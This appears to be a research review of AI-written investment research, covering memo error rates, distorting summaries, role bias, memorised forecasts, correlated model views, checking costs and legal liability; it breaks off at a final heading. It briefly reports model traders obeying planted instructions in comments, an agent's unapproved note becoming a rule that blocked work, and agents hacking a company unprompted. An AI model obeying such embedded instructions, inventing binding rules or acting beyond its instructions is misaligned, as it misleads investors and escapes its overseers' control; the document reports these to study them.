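Codex's memo on the retailer Home Depot, for example, contains seven contradicted claims, but three of them repeat the same false statement, that the company had not disclosed its comparable sales growth. Home Depot had reported growth of 0.8% on this measure, which excludes acquisitions and new stores. The memo gave total sales growth of 14.1% and called the results "constructive", but omitted the figure showing that sales at existing stores had barely grown.

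An investment practitioner who read memos from three of the agents found four recurring kinds of error.

| Kind of error | What goes wrong | Invented example for Harrow Pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The memo uses something from outside the period | A memo on the first half presents a contract signed months later as settled |
| Unit | The figure exists, but its size or sign is wrong | Revenue "fell 6%" when it rose 6% |
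| Context | The figure comes from the wrong place in the right document | The memo takes the revenue growth target from the row for margins |
| Concept | The memo confuses two measures | It reports operating cash flow of £60m as free cash flow, which was £35m after spending on factories |

Timing errors are especially easy to miss. Nothing in Harrow's first-half documents contradicts a claim about a contract signed later, so the software tends to label the claim unresolved instead of wrong.

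The true error rate is probably higher than the rate in the table. Human reviewers agreed with 188 of 200 labels that marked a claim as contradicted, so there were few false alarms. But the number of missed errors is unknown, because the paper has placeholders where the results of its check on "verified" claims should be. The software also left 42% of all claims only partly verified or unresolved. If 2% of those were wrong, that would add about 655 errors to the 1,063 it found.

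Agents that have to find their own sources have done much worse. Haque and colleagues tested deep research agents built on older models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Between 11% and 34% of the claims in the agents' reports did not appear in the sources they cited. Newer models are presumably better, but comparing the two studies doesn't show by how much, because one counted contradictions and the other counted unsupported claims.

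### Summaries that change the decision

A summary can mislead without containing a false statement. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used models to condense each of 300 management discussions from quarterly reports and 297 transcripts of results calls into 20 points. The texts came from companies in the S&P 100, an index of large American companies. Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then used either the full text or the summary to predict whether the share would lose more than 5% over the next quarter (bear), gain more than 5% (bull) or do neither (neutral). These predictions correspond roughly to sell, buy and hold.

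Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers also had them reread the full text.

| What the model read the second time | Calls changed, quarterly reports | Calls changed, results calls |
|---|---|---|
| The full text again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| An ordinary summary by GPT-5.4 mini | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| A summary with instructions to keep context | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| The better of two such summaries, after an AI check against the source | 19.5% | 19.9% |

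Run-to-run variation therefore accounts for less than a quarter of the changes after an ordinary summary. A changed call isn't necessarily a reversal, since a move from bull to neutral also counts. The study measured smaller shifts as well, using

*d* = ½ Σ |*p*(summary) − *p*(full text)|

which adds up the differences in the probabilities given to the three outcomes. If the full text leads to 20% bear, 30% neutral and 50% bull, and the summary to 30%, 45% and 25%, *d* is 0.25. For quarterly reports, the average was 0.153 after an ordinary summary and 0.050 after a rereading.

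Much of the damage came from lost context, such as caveats, comparisons and offsetting facts. These made up 25% of the facts in the quarterly reports but only 9% of those in the summaries. When the researchers added the missing context to summaries that had changed a call, 37% of those calls changed back. Adding the same number of random or routine facts restored only 16% to 19%.

On a results call, executives of the defence company Lockheed Martin said they couldn't yet put a figure on the opportunity from Golden Dome, an American missile defence project. They also warned that they couldn't rule out further problems on older programmes. One summary listed Golden Dome as a main source of growth and left out the warning. That summary led Gemini to a bullish call, while the full transcript and a summary that kept the caveats each led it to a neutral one.

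In *Flippin' heck*, a blog post about the study, Klement (2026) puts Gemini's inconsistency at about 11% for quarterly reports, which implies only about 3% for Claude Haiku. A reader objected that these were cheap, lightweight models. A stronger model might choose its 20 points better, but it would still have to omit most of the document. Even with the limit doubled to 40 points, far more calls changed than with rereading.

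The experiment measures consistency with the call based on the full text, which may itself be wrong. Lee and colleagues also tried the summaries in a commercial system that forecasts share returns. Compared with the full documents, ordinary summaries reduced the correlation between predicted and actual returns by about an eighth, while checked summaries raised it by 8%. Summarizing well can apparently help, but the paper reports only relative changes, so the forecasts may have been weak whichever text the system used.

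### Roles and user profiles

Analysis can also change with what a model knows about its reader. In *The Analyst in the Prompt*, Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 3,575 filings by large American companies and asked for a neutral score of the evidence, from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). They told the models to act as various kinds of investor, such as a short seller, who profits when a share falls. The models could adapt a separate score to the investor, so the role should not have affected the neutral score.

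They estimated the effect of each role by comparing scores for the same filing:

score = (level for this filing) + *β*(role) + error

For the four roles used in the main results, *β* averaged 0.20 in either direction. The roles' scores might differ only because they look up different passages, so the researchers repeated the test with every role reading the same ones, and on average 69% of the effect remained. If a neutral reading of Harrow's accounts scored +0.10, a typical shift would lower a short seller's score to −0.10, or to about −0.04 with the same passages. The choice of passages could matter more in individual cases, and the short seller's score for one filing by the chipmaker AMD changed by 0.50 when the model read neutrally chosen passages.

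The effect is smaller when the model keeps the role of a neutral analyst and the instructions describe the user instead. Replacing "you are a short seller" with a profile of a user worried about losses typically cut the shift by 73%. An assistant with a stored profile describing a portfolio manager as cautious could therefore give her a more negative analysis of Harrow than her colleague gets, even if both ask for a neutral one.

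All twelve models were publicly available to download, including versions of DeepSeek, Llama, Qwen and Gemma, so commercial products may behave differently. The average shift ranged from 0.02 for one Gemma 4 model to 0.40 for Llama 3.1 8B. Larger models did not reliably shift less, as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one of the largest, had a shift of 0.30. The bias that remained with a user profile was two to four times larger for the smallest companies in the sample than for the largest.

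### Forecasts from memory

A model can appear to predict an event that was described in its training data. Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, gave GPT-5.6 Luna only a share's ticker symbol and the dates, and asked whether the share would beat the market around an earnings announcement. The model was right for 59.2% of the announcements made before its training data ended and 53.3% of the later ones. Because the prompt contained no information about the company's business, the higher figure can hardly reflect analysis. But the later group had only 137 announcements, so the drop of 5.9 percentage points could be due to chance.

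A test with Gemini 3.5 Flash is more convincing. On announcements from before the model's training data ended, an agent built on it earned 0.33% per announcement when it saw the company's name, but only 0.01% when Wang hid the names and dates. On later announcements, the agent that saw names lost 0.26% per announcement. The other three models that ran the full test gained little or nothing from seeing names, so a model that remembers events won't necessarily trade on that memory.

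None of the five models Wang tested reliably beat simple rules, such as buying before every announcement. The models mostly bought too, with purchases making up 97% of GPT-5.6 Luna's trades before announcements.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, found a similar lack of skill among ten leading models that traded shares in large Chinese companies from January 2024 to April 2026 with names and dates hidden. Most of the models' returns came from general market movements and the broad types of share they held. Stock picking added nothing for one model and lost money for the other nine. In an earlier check, a model that could see real ticker symbols called one share a "defensive blue-chip", although it had received only price and volume data. With the symbols hidden, it declined to trade in all 25 trials.

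These findings cast doubt on any test that asks a model to forecast events that have already happened. Haque and colleagues generated their AI reports after the professional ones had come out, and in some cases after the companies had published their results. They told the agents to ignore later information, but models can't reliably do so. The forecasts may therefore look better than they would have been at the time.

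### How human analysts compare

Research by human analysts often contains errors. In *Errors and questionable judgments in analysts' DCF models*, Green, Hand and Zhang examined 120 discounted cash flow models that American brokers published in 2012 and 2013. Such a model values a company by forecasting its cash flows and reducing each one to allow for time and risk. The median model contained three errors of theory or execution and four questionable economic judgements. If an analyst valuing Harrow discounted at 8% a year but counted every cash flow one year too early, the valuation would be 8% too high.

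The study's results aren't directly comparable with those for the AI memos, although they look worse. A valuation has more places to go wrong than a summary of results, and the memos weren't allowed to contain one. The study also covers only old models from one country. Still, it shows that AI shouldn't be judged against a flawless human analyst.

Haque and colleagues compared forecasts by people and AI agents for the same companies. The table shows the average forecast error, calculated as the gap between forecast and result, divided by the average of the two.

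| Item forecast | Professional analysts at one firm | Four AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10.6% | 18.7% to 24.7% |
| Operating income | 5.3% | 16.8% to 29.9% |
| Earnings per share | 27.6% | 27.2% to 39.1% |
| Free cash flow | 51.9% | 9.5% to 18.5% |

The professionals were clearly better on revenue and operating income, much worse on free cash flow, and about level with the best agents on earnings per share. The comparison covered only 25 companies and used older AI models, so it is weak evidence of how current models would perform against professionals.

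The agents' price targets were also more optimistic, averaging 4% to 25% above the actual share price after six months, compared with just under 4% for the professionals' targets. The agents had no trading commissions to gain from optimism, so paying for research separately or having a machine write it would not necessarily remove that optimism. The models may have picked it up from text that analysts and companies wrote.

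### What automated checks catch and miss

Luo and colleagues' software is good at checking numbers. It confirms that a figure in the filing refers to the same company, period and accounting measure as the claim, then compares the two. It recalculates growth rates and searches the text for statements without numbers. Wrong values made up 61% to 88% of the errors it found, depending on the agent. It also caught 132 cases in which Codex wrongly said that a company had not disclosed something.

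The Home Depot memo contains two mistakes that such software missed. Its section on the latest quarter gives sales of building materials as $52.8 billion, which is the full-year figure. The whole company sold only $39.7 billion of goods that quarter. The memo also states that no listed item declined, just after reporting that sales of decor fell by 0.3%. The software labelled both claims "partially verified", though a careful reader could have caught both mistakes without opening a filing.

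The software also set aside about 12% of claims as unsuitable for fact-checking, including the memo's "constructive" verdict. This check can't detect a missing caveat or a slanted judgement if every remaining fact is correct. Investors often act on the conclusion, so it is the part that most needs a human reader.

Some errors arise in the research process. Lozovoy describes how two sentences that an AI agent wrote as a working thought ended up in his team's record of rules. Nobody had approved them, but later agents treated them as binding, and they eventually blocked a piece of work. Comparing the finished report with company filings wouldn't have revealed the problem.

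The reference answers used for checking can also be wrong. In *The Checking Problem* (2026), an independent researcher's study of AI in financial firms, Ahuja marked two models' correct answers wrong because of a mistake in the answer key. Every automated check passed, and Ahuja found the mistake only because one result looked implausible.

### What checking costs and who pays

Ahuja tested four models on six kinds of document work, such as extracting a fund's fees and reconciling account balances, to find how much of the output a person must check so that no more than 1% of it is wrong.

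| What the AI tool does | Accuracy | Share a person must check | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives an answer | 96.2% | 100% | 9.7 seconds |
| Also cites sources and states its confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 11.9 seconds |
| Also checks its own answer | 94.8% | 44% | 22.1 seconds |

Citations and confidence ratings made the answers no more accurate, but they let reviewers concentrate on the doubtful ones. Even so, more than 1% of the output was wrong after review in 3 of 20 tests with confidence ratings and 4 of 20 with self-checking. When the models summarised long filings, the task closest to investment research, their confidence ratings were barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so a reviewer of research memos should expect to check more than half.

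Writing the memos cost far less than checking them would. Based on Luo and colleagues' figures, a memo cost about $1.50 with GPT-5.5 and 4 cents with qwen3.8-flash, and the cheaper model's memos were only slightly more likely to contain an error. The average memo had 54 claims. If checking each claim takes a person two minutes, at $60 an hour, a full check costs $108, about 70 times as much as the more expensive memo. Memos had an average of 0.74 known errors, so checking would cost about $146 per known error.

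A broker that checks a memo before sending it to five managers spends $108 once. If the five managers each generate and check their own memo, they spend $540 in total. Under joint payment, clients may fund the broker's checking as part of the price of its research. A manager who replaces the broker's report with an in-house memo takes on the cost of checking, and can save more by skipping the check.

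*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that this temptation will grow because computing power keeps making output cheaper, while verification depends on scarce experts and on how long it takes to learn whether the output was right. That can take a year for a price target on Harrow. The argument is theoretical. Better software should make facts easier to check, but it can't shorten the wait to see whether a forecast was right.

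Whether checking is worthwhile depends on how much money a manager will invest based on the memo. Suppose one error in 20 would lead to a bad trade. A $108 check then pays for itself if a bad trade costs more than about $2,900, or 0.15% of a $2 million order. A manager about to place that order should check the memo. A manager screening 500 small companies for ideas would pay $750 for the memos and $54,000 to check them all, so they almost certainly won't check them all. AI could therefore extend coverage to small companies through memos that hardly anyone checks, and few other analysts cover those companies and could notice a mistake.

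## When many analyses come from similar models

A portfolio manager who can't check every memo on Harrow Pumps might instead ask eight models for an earnings forecast and average the results. As with human analysts' forecasts, averaging cancels errors in opposite directions, but it doesn't remove a mistake that all eight share, such as counting revenue from a contract that Harrow hasn't signed.

### Why shared errors survive averaging

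Suppose each of *N* forecasts has an error with a standard deviation of *σ*, and the errors of any two forecasts have a correlation of *ρ*. To find the variance of the average, add up *N* variances of *σ*² and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of *ρσ*², then divide by *N*². The result is

Var(average) = (1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*²

Adding forecasts shrinks the first term. The second doesn't contain *N*, so it would remain even with a thousand forecasts. Dividing *σ*² by this variance gives the effective number of independent views,

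effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

which is how many fully independent forecasts would produce an equally accurate average. The table applies both formulas to eight forecasts for Harrow, each with a typical error of 4p.

| Correlation of errors | Typical error of the average | Effective number of views | Most views possible, however many forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41p | 8 | No limit |
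| 0.1 (assumed) | 1.84p | 4.7 | 10 |
| 0.48 (implied by simulated trading) | 2.95p | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 4.00p | 1 | 1 |

Companies on London's Main Market lost about one in nine of their analysts after 2018. With a correlation of 0.1, going from nine analysts to eight lowers the effective number from 5.0 to 4.7. Keeping eight analysts but raising the correlation to 0.48 lowers it much further, from 4.7 to 1.8, and coverage statistics would not change.

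More accurate forecasts could make up for the higher correlation. Eight forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.48 produce as accurate an average as eight with a correlation of 0.1 if the typical error of each more correlated forecast is about 38% smaller.

The formula also assumes that errors centre on zero. If every forecast for every company has the same 2p upward bias but the errors are otherwise unrelated, the correlation is zero and averaging the forecasts leaves the 2p bias in place. A low correlation therefore doesn't rule out shared optimism.

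### How alike human analysts are

The figure of 0.1 is probably too low for human analysts. If the standard deviation of their forecasts is *d*, the correlation of their errors is 1 − *d*²/*σ*². For example, if Harrow's analysts typically miss by 6p but differ from one another by only 2p, the correlation is 0.89. Analysts' forecasts are usually closer to one another than to the result, and Solonaru and Tornea found that the consensus was 18% too high on average, which also suggests a large shared error.

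Much of that error comes from events nobody could have foreseen. If a flood closes Harrow's factory, every forecast turns out too high, and a more varied group of analysts would have done no better. A high correlation therefore doesn't prove that analysts copy one another. It also isn't comparable with the 0.48 in the table, which comes from trades rather than earnings forecasts. A fair test would compare people and models on the same companies and quarters.

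Human analysts have reasons to agree, since they read each other's reports, hear the same guidance from executives and risk less by being wrong with others than by being wrong alone. But Chen and Jiang, in *Analysts’ Weighting of Private and Public Information*, found that analysts on average gave their private information more weight than was best for accuracy, especially when their forecasts were more favourable than the consensus. This overweighting makes individual forecasts less accurate but may help an investor who averages them, because it preserves differences between them.

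AI could reduce those differences. Veldkamp's model predicts that investors crowd into buying the same information because it is cheaper when many others buy it, and access to a popular language model costs less than any analyst's report.

### Whether better models are more alike

The 0.48 comes from *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, in which Ross, So and colleagues gave each of seven models 64 invented trading scenarios. The scenarios varied the gap between price and fair value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. The researchers then removed the part of each model's trades that the gap explained and compared what was left across all 21 pairs of models.

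The leftover trades were more alike in pairs of more capable models. Having the same company make both models had no detectable effect on this similarity. A single model's leftover trades had a variance of 0.021. Averaging over any number of models could not reduce the variance below 0.010, about 48% of the single-model variance.

These leftovers include more than errors, since two models that both respond sensibly to analysts' views will trade alike. The 21 pairs also overlap, with each model appearing in six of them, so they provide weaker evidence than 21 independent observations would. But research outside finance has also found similarities between models. Ross and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, which found roughly 60% agreement on wrong answers, and one by Goel and colleagues in which agreement rose with capability.

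Similar trades can help correct a wrong price. In a simulated market where one family of models traded alongside random traders, the share's true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. Once models had replaced all the random traders, the price was on average $1.33 away from the true value with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini, the least capable of the three, kept the price closest to the true value because it placed the largest orders when the price was wrong.

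The researchers then gave every agent the same eight comments in each round, all saying that the fair-value estimate was 25–30% too high and telling the agents to trade on a lower one. Suppose Harrow wins a contract that makes its shares worth 630p, but they still trade at 525p. Agents that follow the comments would lower the 630p estimate to between 485p and 504p and sell shares they should buy. When only models traded, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as when only random traders did. Claude Sonnet traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral and mixed.

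The result partly reflects how readily the models follow instructions, because the comments contained one. It also shows the effect of a shared source more than of a shared model. All the models tested did badly, so asking several of them about the same misleading material would give a manager little protection. Human traders might also have sold after reading eight unanimous warnings, but the simulation included none for comparison.

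### Three models that nearly always say buy

*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) recorded daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on the shares of 24 large American companies, mostly in technology, from February to November 2026. The models made each call before the outcome was known, so they couldn't have memorized it.

On 189 occasions, all three models made a buy or sell call on the same share on the same day. These calls were unanimous buys 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% of the time after a market fall. The models' errors over roughly the next month had a correlation of 0.96, so the three were equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.96), or 1.03, independent views. A majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, compared with an expected 64.9% for three independent models with the same average accuracy.

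The correlation of 0.96 is little evidence of how the models reasoned. If all three rate a share "buy", they are all right when it rises and all wrong when it falls, so near-unanimous calls produce a correlation near 1 whatever the reasons behind them. The sample also excludes days when any model rated the share "hold". Gemini made 685 buy or sell calls and DeepSeek made 746, most of them when at least one other model made no such call. The models evidently differed in when they took a position, although they rarely took opposite ones.

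| Source of calls | Buys | Sells | Sells as a share of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1,089 | 20 | 1.8% |
| Gemini | 627 | 58 | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek | 541 | 205 | 27.5% |
| Zhang's own judgement | 830 | 3 | 0.4% |

The human in this comparison was more bullish than any of the models. That is only one person, but it fits sell-side analysts' preference for "buy", which AI may have inherited. Unanimous buys still had some value in calm markets, where they were right 61.9% of the time, compared with 53.2% of all the shares' monthly returns being positive. Zhang did not adjust that gap for risk. The study covers one investor's list of shares and one sell-off, and doesn't show whether trades based on these calls moved prices.

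### From similar views to similar orders

Investors who agree about Harrow affect its price only if they trade. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, simulated markets with 15 agents, five each running small versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. They kept the agents the same and changed only the wording of an announcement.

In one experiment on a company's layoff announcement, Mistral agents made up a third of the agents throughout. They placed 17.5% of the orders when the announcement gave only the facts, and 57.4% when it also explained the layoffs. Across 30 matched markets, the balance went from 54 more sell orders than buy orders to 55 more buy orders than sell orders. A company's press office could therefore influence which models trade on its news, even if investors keep using the same models.

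A change in who trades doesn't always change the balance of orders. In another experiment, about a share issue, adding interpretation to a plain announcement raised Qwen's share of the orders by 48 percentage points, but net selling rose only from 26 orders to 29 because the models' responses offset one another. In a later test with six new events, adding one favourable and one unfavourable comment to the same facts shifted an average of 21% of trading decisions between model families. A repeat with different wording shifted 14%, but in half of the events different families gained. The mix of models that trade is therefore unstable, and it is hard to predict which model will dominate. These were small, old models, and the experiments did not measure whether prices became less accurate.

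In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) found that similar views matter less for the market as a whole than one might expect. Kohli simulated AI advisers that form views, check risk and trade for many clients, using American share returns from 1990 to 2022. One company had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. At that level of concentration, the advisers' views were equivalent to about 2.0 independent ones, however many clients they served. This result doesn't independently support the 0.48 figure, which Kohli took from Ross and colleagues and built into the model.

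Greater concentration did not make market-wide selling worse. An adviser that prefers Harrow to another pump maker sells the other company's shares to buy Harrow's, so shared views mostly concentrate money in particular companies. The market-wide selling came from automatic rules, such as reducing a client's shareholdings when volatility rises or losses exceed 15%. Advisers that checked these rules daily and traded at once caused 1.5 to 1.9 times as much extreme selling as advisers with identical views that reviewed each client monthly.

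Concentration did matter when a single model went wrong. The table shows the largest fall in the market after five days of misleading signals.

| Who received the misleading signals | Share of AI advisers affected | Largest fall in the market |
|---|---|---|
| The leading provider, at consumer market shares | 80% | 1.05% |
| The leading provider, at business market shares | 40% | 0.67% |
| One of ten equal providers | 10% | 0.19% |
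| Every provider | 100% | 1.22% to 1.28% |

Kohli also simulated past crashes with AI advisers running 10% of the market. The advisers deepened the 2020 fall by 8.6 percentage points but made the 2008 trough slightly shallower, because they sold early and bought back before the bottom. The size of such estimates depends heavily on assumptions about how strongly orders move prices. The finding about automatic rules is more useful for judging research, because it suggests that similar reports mainly threaten the pricing of individual shares.

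### Evidence from real trading

Studies of real markets are less controlled than the simulations, but they include the people whom the simulations leave out. The IMF and the Bank of England, among others, have warned that investors using the same AI tools may trade together. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) looked for this during 21 ChatGPT outages in American trading hours in 2023 and 2024. It compared 2,340 shares during each outage with the same shares at the same time of day over the previous five trading days.

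During ChatGPT outages, trading by small investors fell by about 6%, and shares moved together less. The strongest common pattern across the market explained 11.4% of price movements during outages, compared with 17.0% at other times. Price volatility fell by 9%, and the market-wide part of it fell by 27.5%, more than twice as much as the part specific to each company.

He concludes that ChatGPT makes small investors' beliefs more alike and that these investors overreact together. Cheng and colleagues also found lower volatility during outages, but they gave a more favourable explanation, that fewer well-informed people were trading. If ChatGPT helps investors apply news about interest rates to every share at once, shares will move together because prices are more accurate.

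Reversals help distinguish the two explanations, since a price that overreacts should later recover. When ChatGPT was available, prices tended to fall further within minutes of net selling by small investors, then recover over the next few days. This pattern weakened during outages, as the overreaction explanation predicts, but most of the estimates were significant only at the 10% level. Net buying showed no such reversal, and outages did not significantly change how one-sided small investors' orders were. The overreaction was weaker at companies with more recent news, which is consistent with models giving more varied answers when they have more information.

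Other evidence is mixed. Zhang cites a study by J. Wang in which orders for hard-to-understand companies became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch. But *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption*, which attributes the early peak in efficiency gains to shared errors, also finds that small investors' trading results improved relative to institutions'. That would be surprising if ChatGPT's main effect were to make small investors overreact. The outage evidence gives good reason to think that AI makes investors' trades more alike, but much weaker reason to think that this makes prices worse. None of these studies had data on which investors used ChatGPT or what they asked it.

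### Whether AI copies the crowd

People can also reach the same view by copying one another, and AI seems better at avoiding this. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, gave language models a classic experiment originally run with financial professionals. Each trader receives a private hint about what a share is worth and sees what earlier traders did. In what economists call an information cascade, the first three traders might buy and the fourth might follow them despite a discouraging hint, so later traders learn nothing from her purchase.

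According to the summary in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), the models followed their private hints 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. Cascades appeared in up to 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'. But Hansen and Lee could get the models to follow the crowd when that was rational by telling them to maximise profit.

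The experiment gives every trader a different hint, which removes the main reason to expect AI analyses to agree. Liu, in a conference discussion also titled *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, objects that almost all the information available to AI is public. Eight models that read the same annual report from Harrow can reach the same wrong conclusion without seeing one another's answers. Liu also points out that the human results date from before 2009 and that the comparison leaves out people who work with AI.

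Other experiments also show sound judgement but little variety. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), AI traders usually kept prices near a share's true value and avoided the booms and crashes common among people. But their final wealth varied less than people's, which suggests they used a narrower range of strategies.

Models may also copy opinions from the text they are given. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI traders, describes a test called Fin-Bias in which models repeated analysts' ratings from their input. If many managers load the same large bank's "buy" report on Harrow into their AI systems, the systems may make one analyst's opinion look like agreement among many. The survey found no study that had applied standard measures of herding to live trading by AI agents. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model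 Risk to Systemic Risk* reports that experiments have not tested whether agents become more alike in a crisis.

### How to get different views

Buying from more AI companies has a limited effect on the diversity of views if the models share training text and read the same documents. In Kohli's formula, spreading clients evenly over a very large number of providers would raise the effective number of views from 2.0 to only 3.5. Increasing the share of variation in views due to client-specific information from 40% to 70% would raise it more, to about four, even with one dominant provider.

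For research on Harrow, such information could be a manager's notes from a factory visit or an analyst's calls to water utilities. Suppose the manager has the eight AI forecasts from the earlier table, with a correlation of 0.48, and can add one from an analyst whose errors are unrelated to theirs. The analyst is no more accurate than the models, with a typical error of 4p.

| What the manager does | Typical error of the average |
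|---|---|
| Uses only the eight AI forecasts | 2.95p |
| Adds a ninth AI forecast of the same kind | 2.93p |
| Adds the independent analyst and counts all nine equally | 2.66p |
| Adds the independent analyst and gives her 35% of the weight | 2.38p |
| Adds random noise, with a standard deviation of 4p, to each AI forecast | 3.27p |

The ninth AI forecast adds almost nothing, while the independent analyst adds far more than her individual record suggests. A manager who ranked research providers by forecast accuracy alone would score her the same as a model. The example overstates her advantage somewhat, since a flood at the factory would make her wrong along with everyone else. Her advantage also depends on doing her own work, because if she starts from a draft by one of the same models, her errors will resemble theirs.

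In the last row, adding noise lowers the correlation to 0.24 and raises the effective number of views from 1.8 to 3.0, but it makes the average worse, so variety isn't valuable for its own sake. Prompts can have the same effect, because telling one model to think like a short seller and another like an optimist produces different answers without adding any facts. It would be more useful to have one model study public tender documents and another study the notes on Harrow's pension fund, then combine their findings.

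Investors also have a financial reason to seek different views. Alsahli (2026), in *AI Herding, Retail Investors, and New Sources of Alpha*, a CFA Institute blog article, argues that people who use the same tool will make the same mistakes and push prices too far, which creates profits for professionals who judge independently. This applies Grossman and Stiglitz's reasoning to shared errors. Trading for those profits should limit how far prices stray, but the profits have to cover the cost of the independent research. A 20p error in Harrow's price is worth £80,000 to a manager who can trade 400,000 shares. If a company is so small that the manager can buy only £50,000 of its shares, a similar error is worth about £2,000, and probably nobody will pay an analyst to find it.

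## Who answers for automated research, and what supervisors can see

A broker that publishes investment research is responsible for it under EU, British and American law, whether a person or a model wrote the draft. In practice, a regulator can punish the broker for careless work, but an investor who lost money because of a mistake rarely gets it back.

### One wrong figure, from the AI company to the saver

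Suppose a London broker's AI tool takes last year's operating margin from Harrow Pumps' annual report and records it as 12%, when the accounts show 11%. The analyst expects the margin to stay at 12%, so she sets a price target of 630p and rates the shares a "buy". With the correct figure, she would have set a target of 574p and rated them a "hold". An asset manager reads her report and buys 400,000 shares at 525p for a £200 million fund. When Harrow's next results show another margin of 11%, the price falls to 485p. The fund loses £160,000, or 0.08% of its value, and a saver with £50,000 in it loses £40.

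The AI company that supplied the tool has little legal responsibility for this loss. Ghetti, Novelli and colleagues point out in *Why Europe Needs a 'MiFID III' for the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that software developers fall entirely outside MiFID II. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that covers every industry, requires makers of general-purpose models to document them for the firms that build on them, but doesn't make them liable for a wrong margin. New EU product liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not money lost on shares. That leaves the broker's contract with the AI company, which usually disclaims accuracy and caps compensation.

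The broker has clearer duties. Article 20 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation requires anyone who produces investment recommendations to take reasonable care to present information objectively. Under the more detailed rules in Delegated Regulation 2016/958, the broker must name the people who produced the report, separate facts from estimates, say so if it doubts a source, and be able to justify the recommendation to a regulator on request. Britain kept almost the same rules when it left the EU.

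Reasonable care allows for some mistakes, so a regulator would want to know how the broker checked the margin. An analyst who opened the annual report and misread a line made an ordinary mistake. The broker would struggle to claim reasonable care if nobody opened the report, since about four in ten of the AI-written memos that Luo and colleagues tested contained an error.

British rules also apply to individuals. Analysts must work with due skill, care and diligence, and the Senior Managers Regime makes named executives responsible for particular parts of a firm. The FCA can fine an executive if her department breaks the rules and she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for the FCA, found that no firm wanted to change this model of accountability. Mills agrees that the model still applies, but expects that firms and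 regulators will have to work out how it operates as AI systems become more autonomous.

A bank that uses AI can also break the rules on conflicts of interest unintentionally. EU law requires banks to keep their analysts independent of colleagues whose interests might conflict with those of the research's readers. If all of a bank's staff use the same AI system, and it can search the corporate finance team's files, its answer to an analyst's question about Harrow might draw on a confidential plan to issue shares. The analyst may not realise where the answer came from, but the bank is still responsible for keeping the two departments apart.

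Under the SEC's Regulation AC, an American analyst must certify that a report accurately reflects her views and disclose whether her pay depended on them. The analyst in the example could sign this honestly, because she believed Harrow was worth 630p. The certification protects investors from analysts who don't mean what they write, but not from mistakes. Catching mistakes is the broker's job, since FINRA requires brokers to supervise their staff and communications. In 2024, FINRA reminded brokers that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool.

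The asset manager must choose investments carefully, but it doesn't guarantee the result. If it read other research on Harrow and had good grounds to trust this broker, it has probably met its duty. Its annual quality review might help to show that it had those grounds. It could try to recover the £160,000 from the broker, but it would have to explain why it spent £2.1 million relying on a figure that anyone could have checked in the annual report.

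The saver has the weakest claim. English courts generally limit claims for careless statements to people the author expected to rely on them, and she never saw the report. She could complain to the fund manager and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms. But a manager who took reasonable care owes her nothing, and few people would pursue a claim for £40. The fund's investors therefore bear the loss, though they had no chance to check the margin.

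### A report that nobody signs

If the broker publishes the model's text automatically, without an analyst's name, its own duties in the EU and Britain hardly change, because the rules on recommendations apply to companies as well as people. It would still have to take reasonable care and justify the "buy" to a regulator. But it would have nobody to name as the report's producer, so no analyst's reputation would depend on the margin being right. A company that sells machine-written research without being a broker would have similar duties in the EU, since the Market Abuse Regulation covers anyone whose main business is producing recommendations.

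The American certification rule is harder to apply to automated research. It covers reports "prepared by a research analyst", defining an analyst as a natural person with primary responsibility for the content. Read literally, the rule doesn't require a certificate for a report that no person prepared. The SEC could argue that whoever set up the system and decided to publish its output was primarily responsible. The rule's wording, which dates from 2003, doesn't settle the question. FINRA's rules are clearer, because they require a qualified supervisor to approve research before a broker distributes it to retail investors.

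A fraud case would be harder still. American securities fraud usually requires scienter, meaning intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness. Hall, in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, asks whether anything could substitute for scienter when no person is behind a financial crime. He starts from a cyberattack in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company without human instruction. A false margin in an unsigned report is much less serious, but the same difficulty arises if nobody at the broker knew about it. The SEC's best argument might be that publishing unchecked output is itself reckless.

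The AI Act gives publishers a modest reason to keep people involved. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A report for paying clients may not count as informing the public, although a free report on a large bank might. The Act doesn't specify how thorough the review must be, so a broker might avoid disclosure with a review that checks none of the figures.

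### A chatbot's answer to a retail investor

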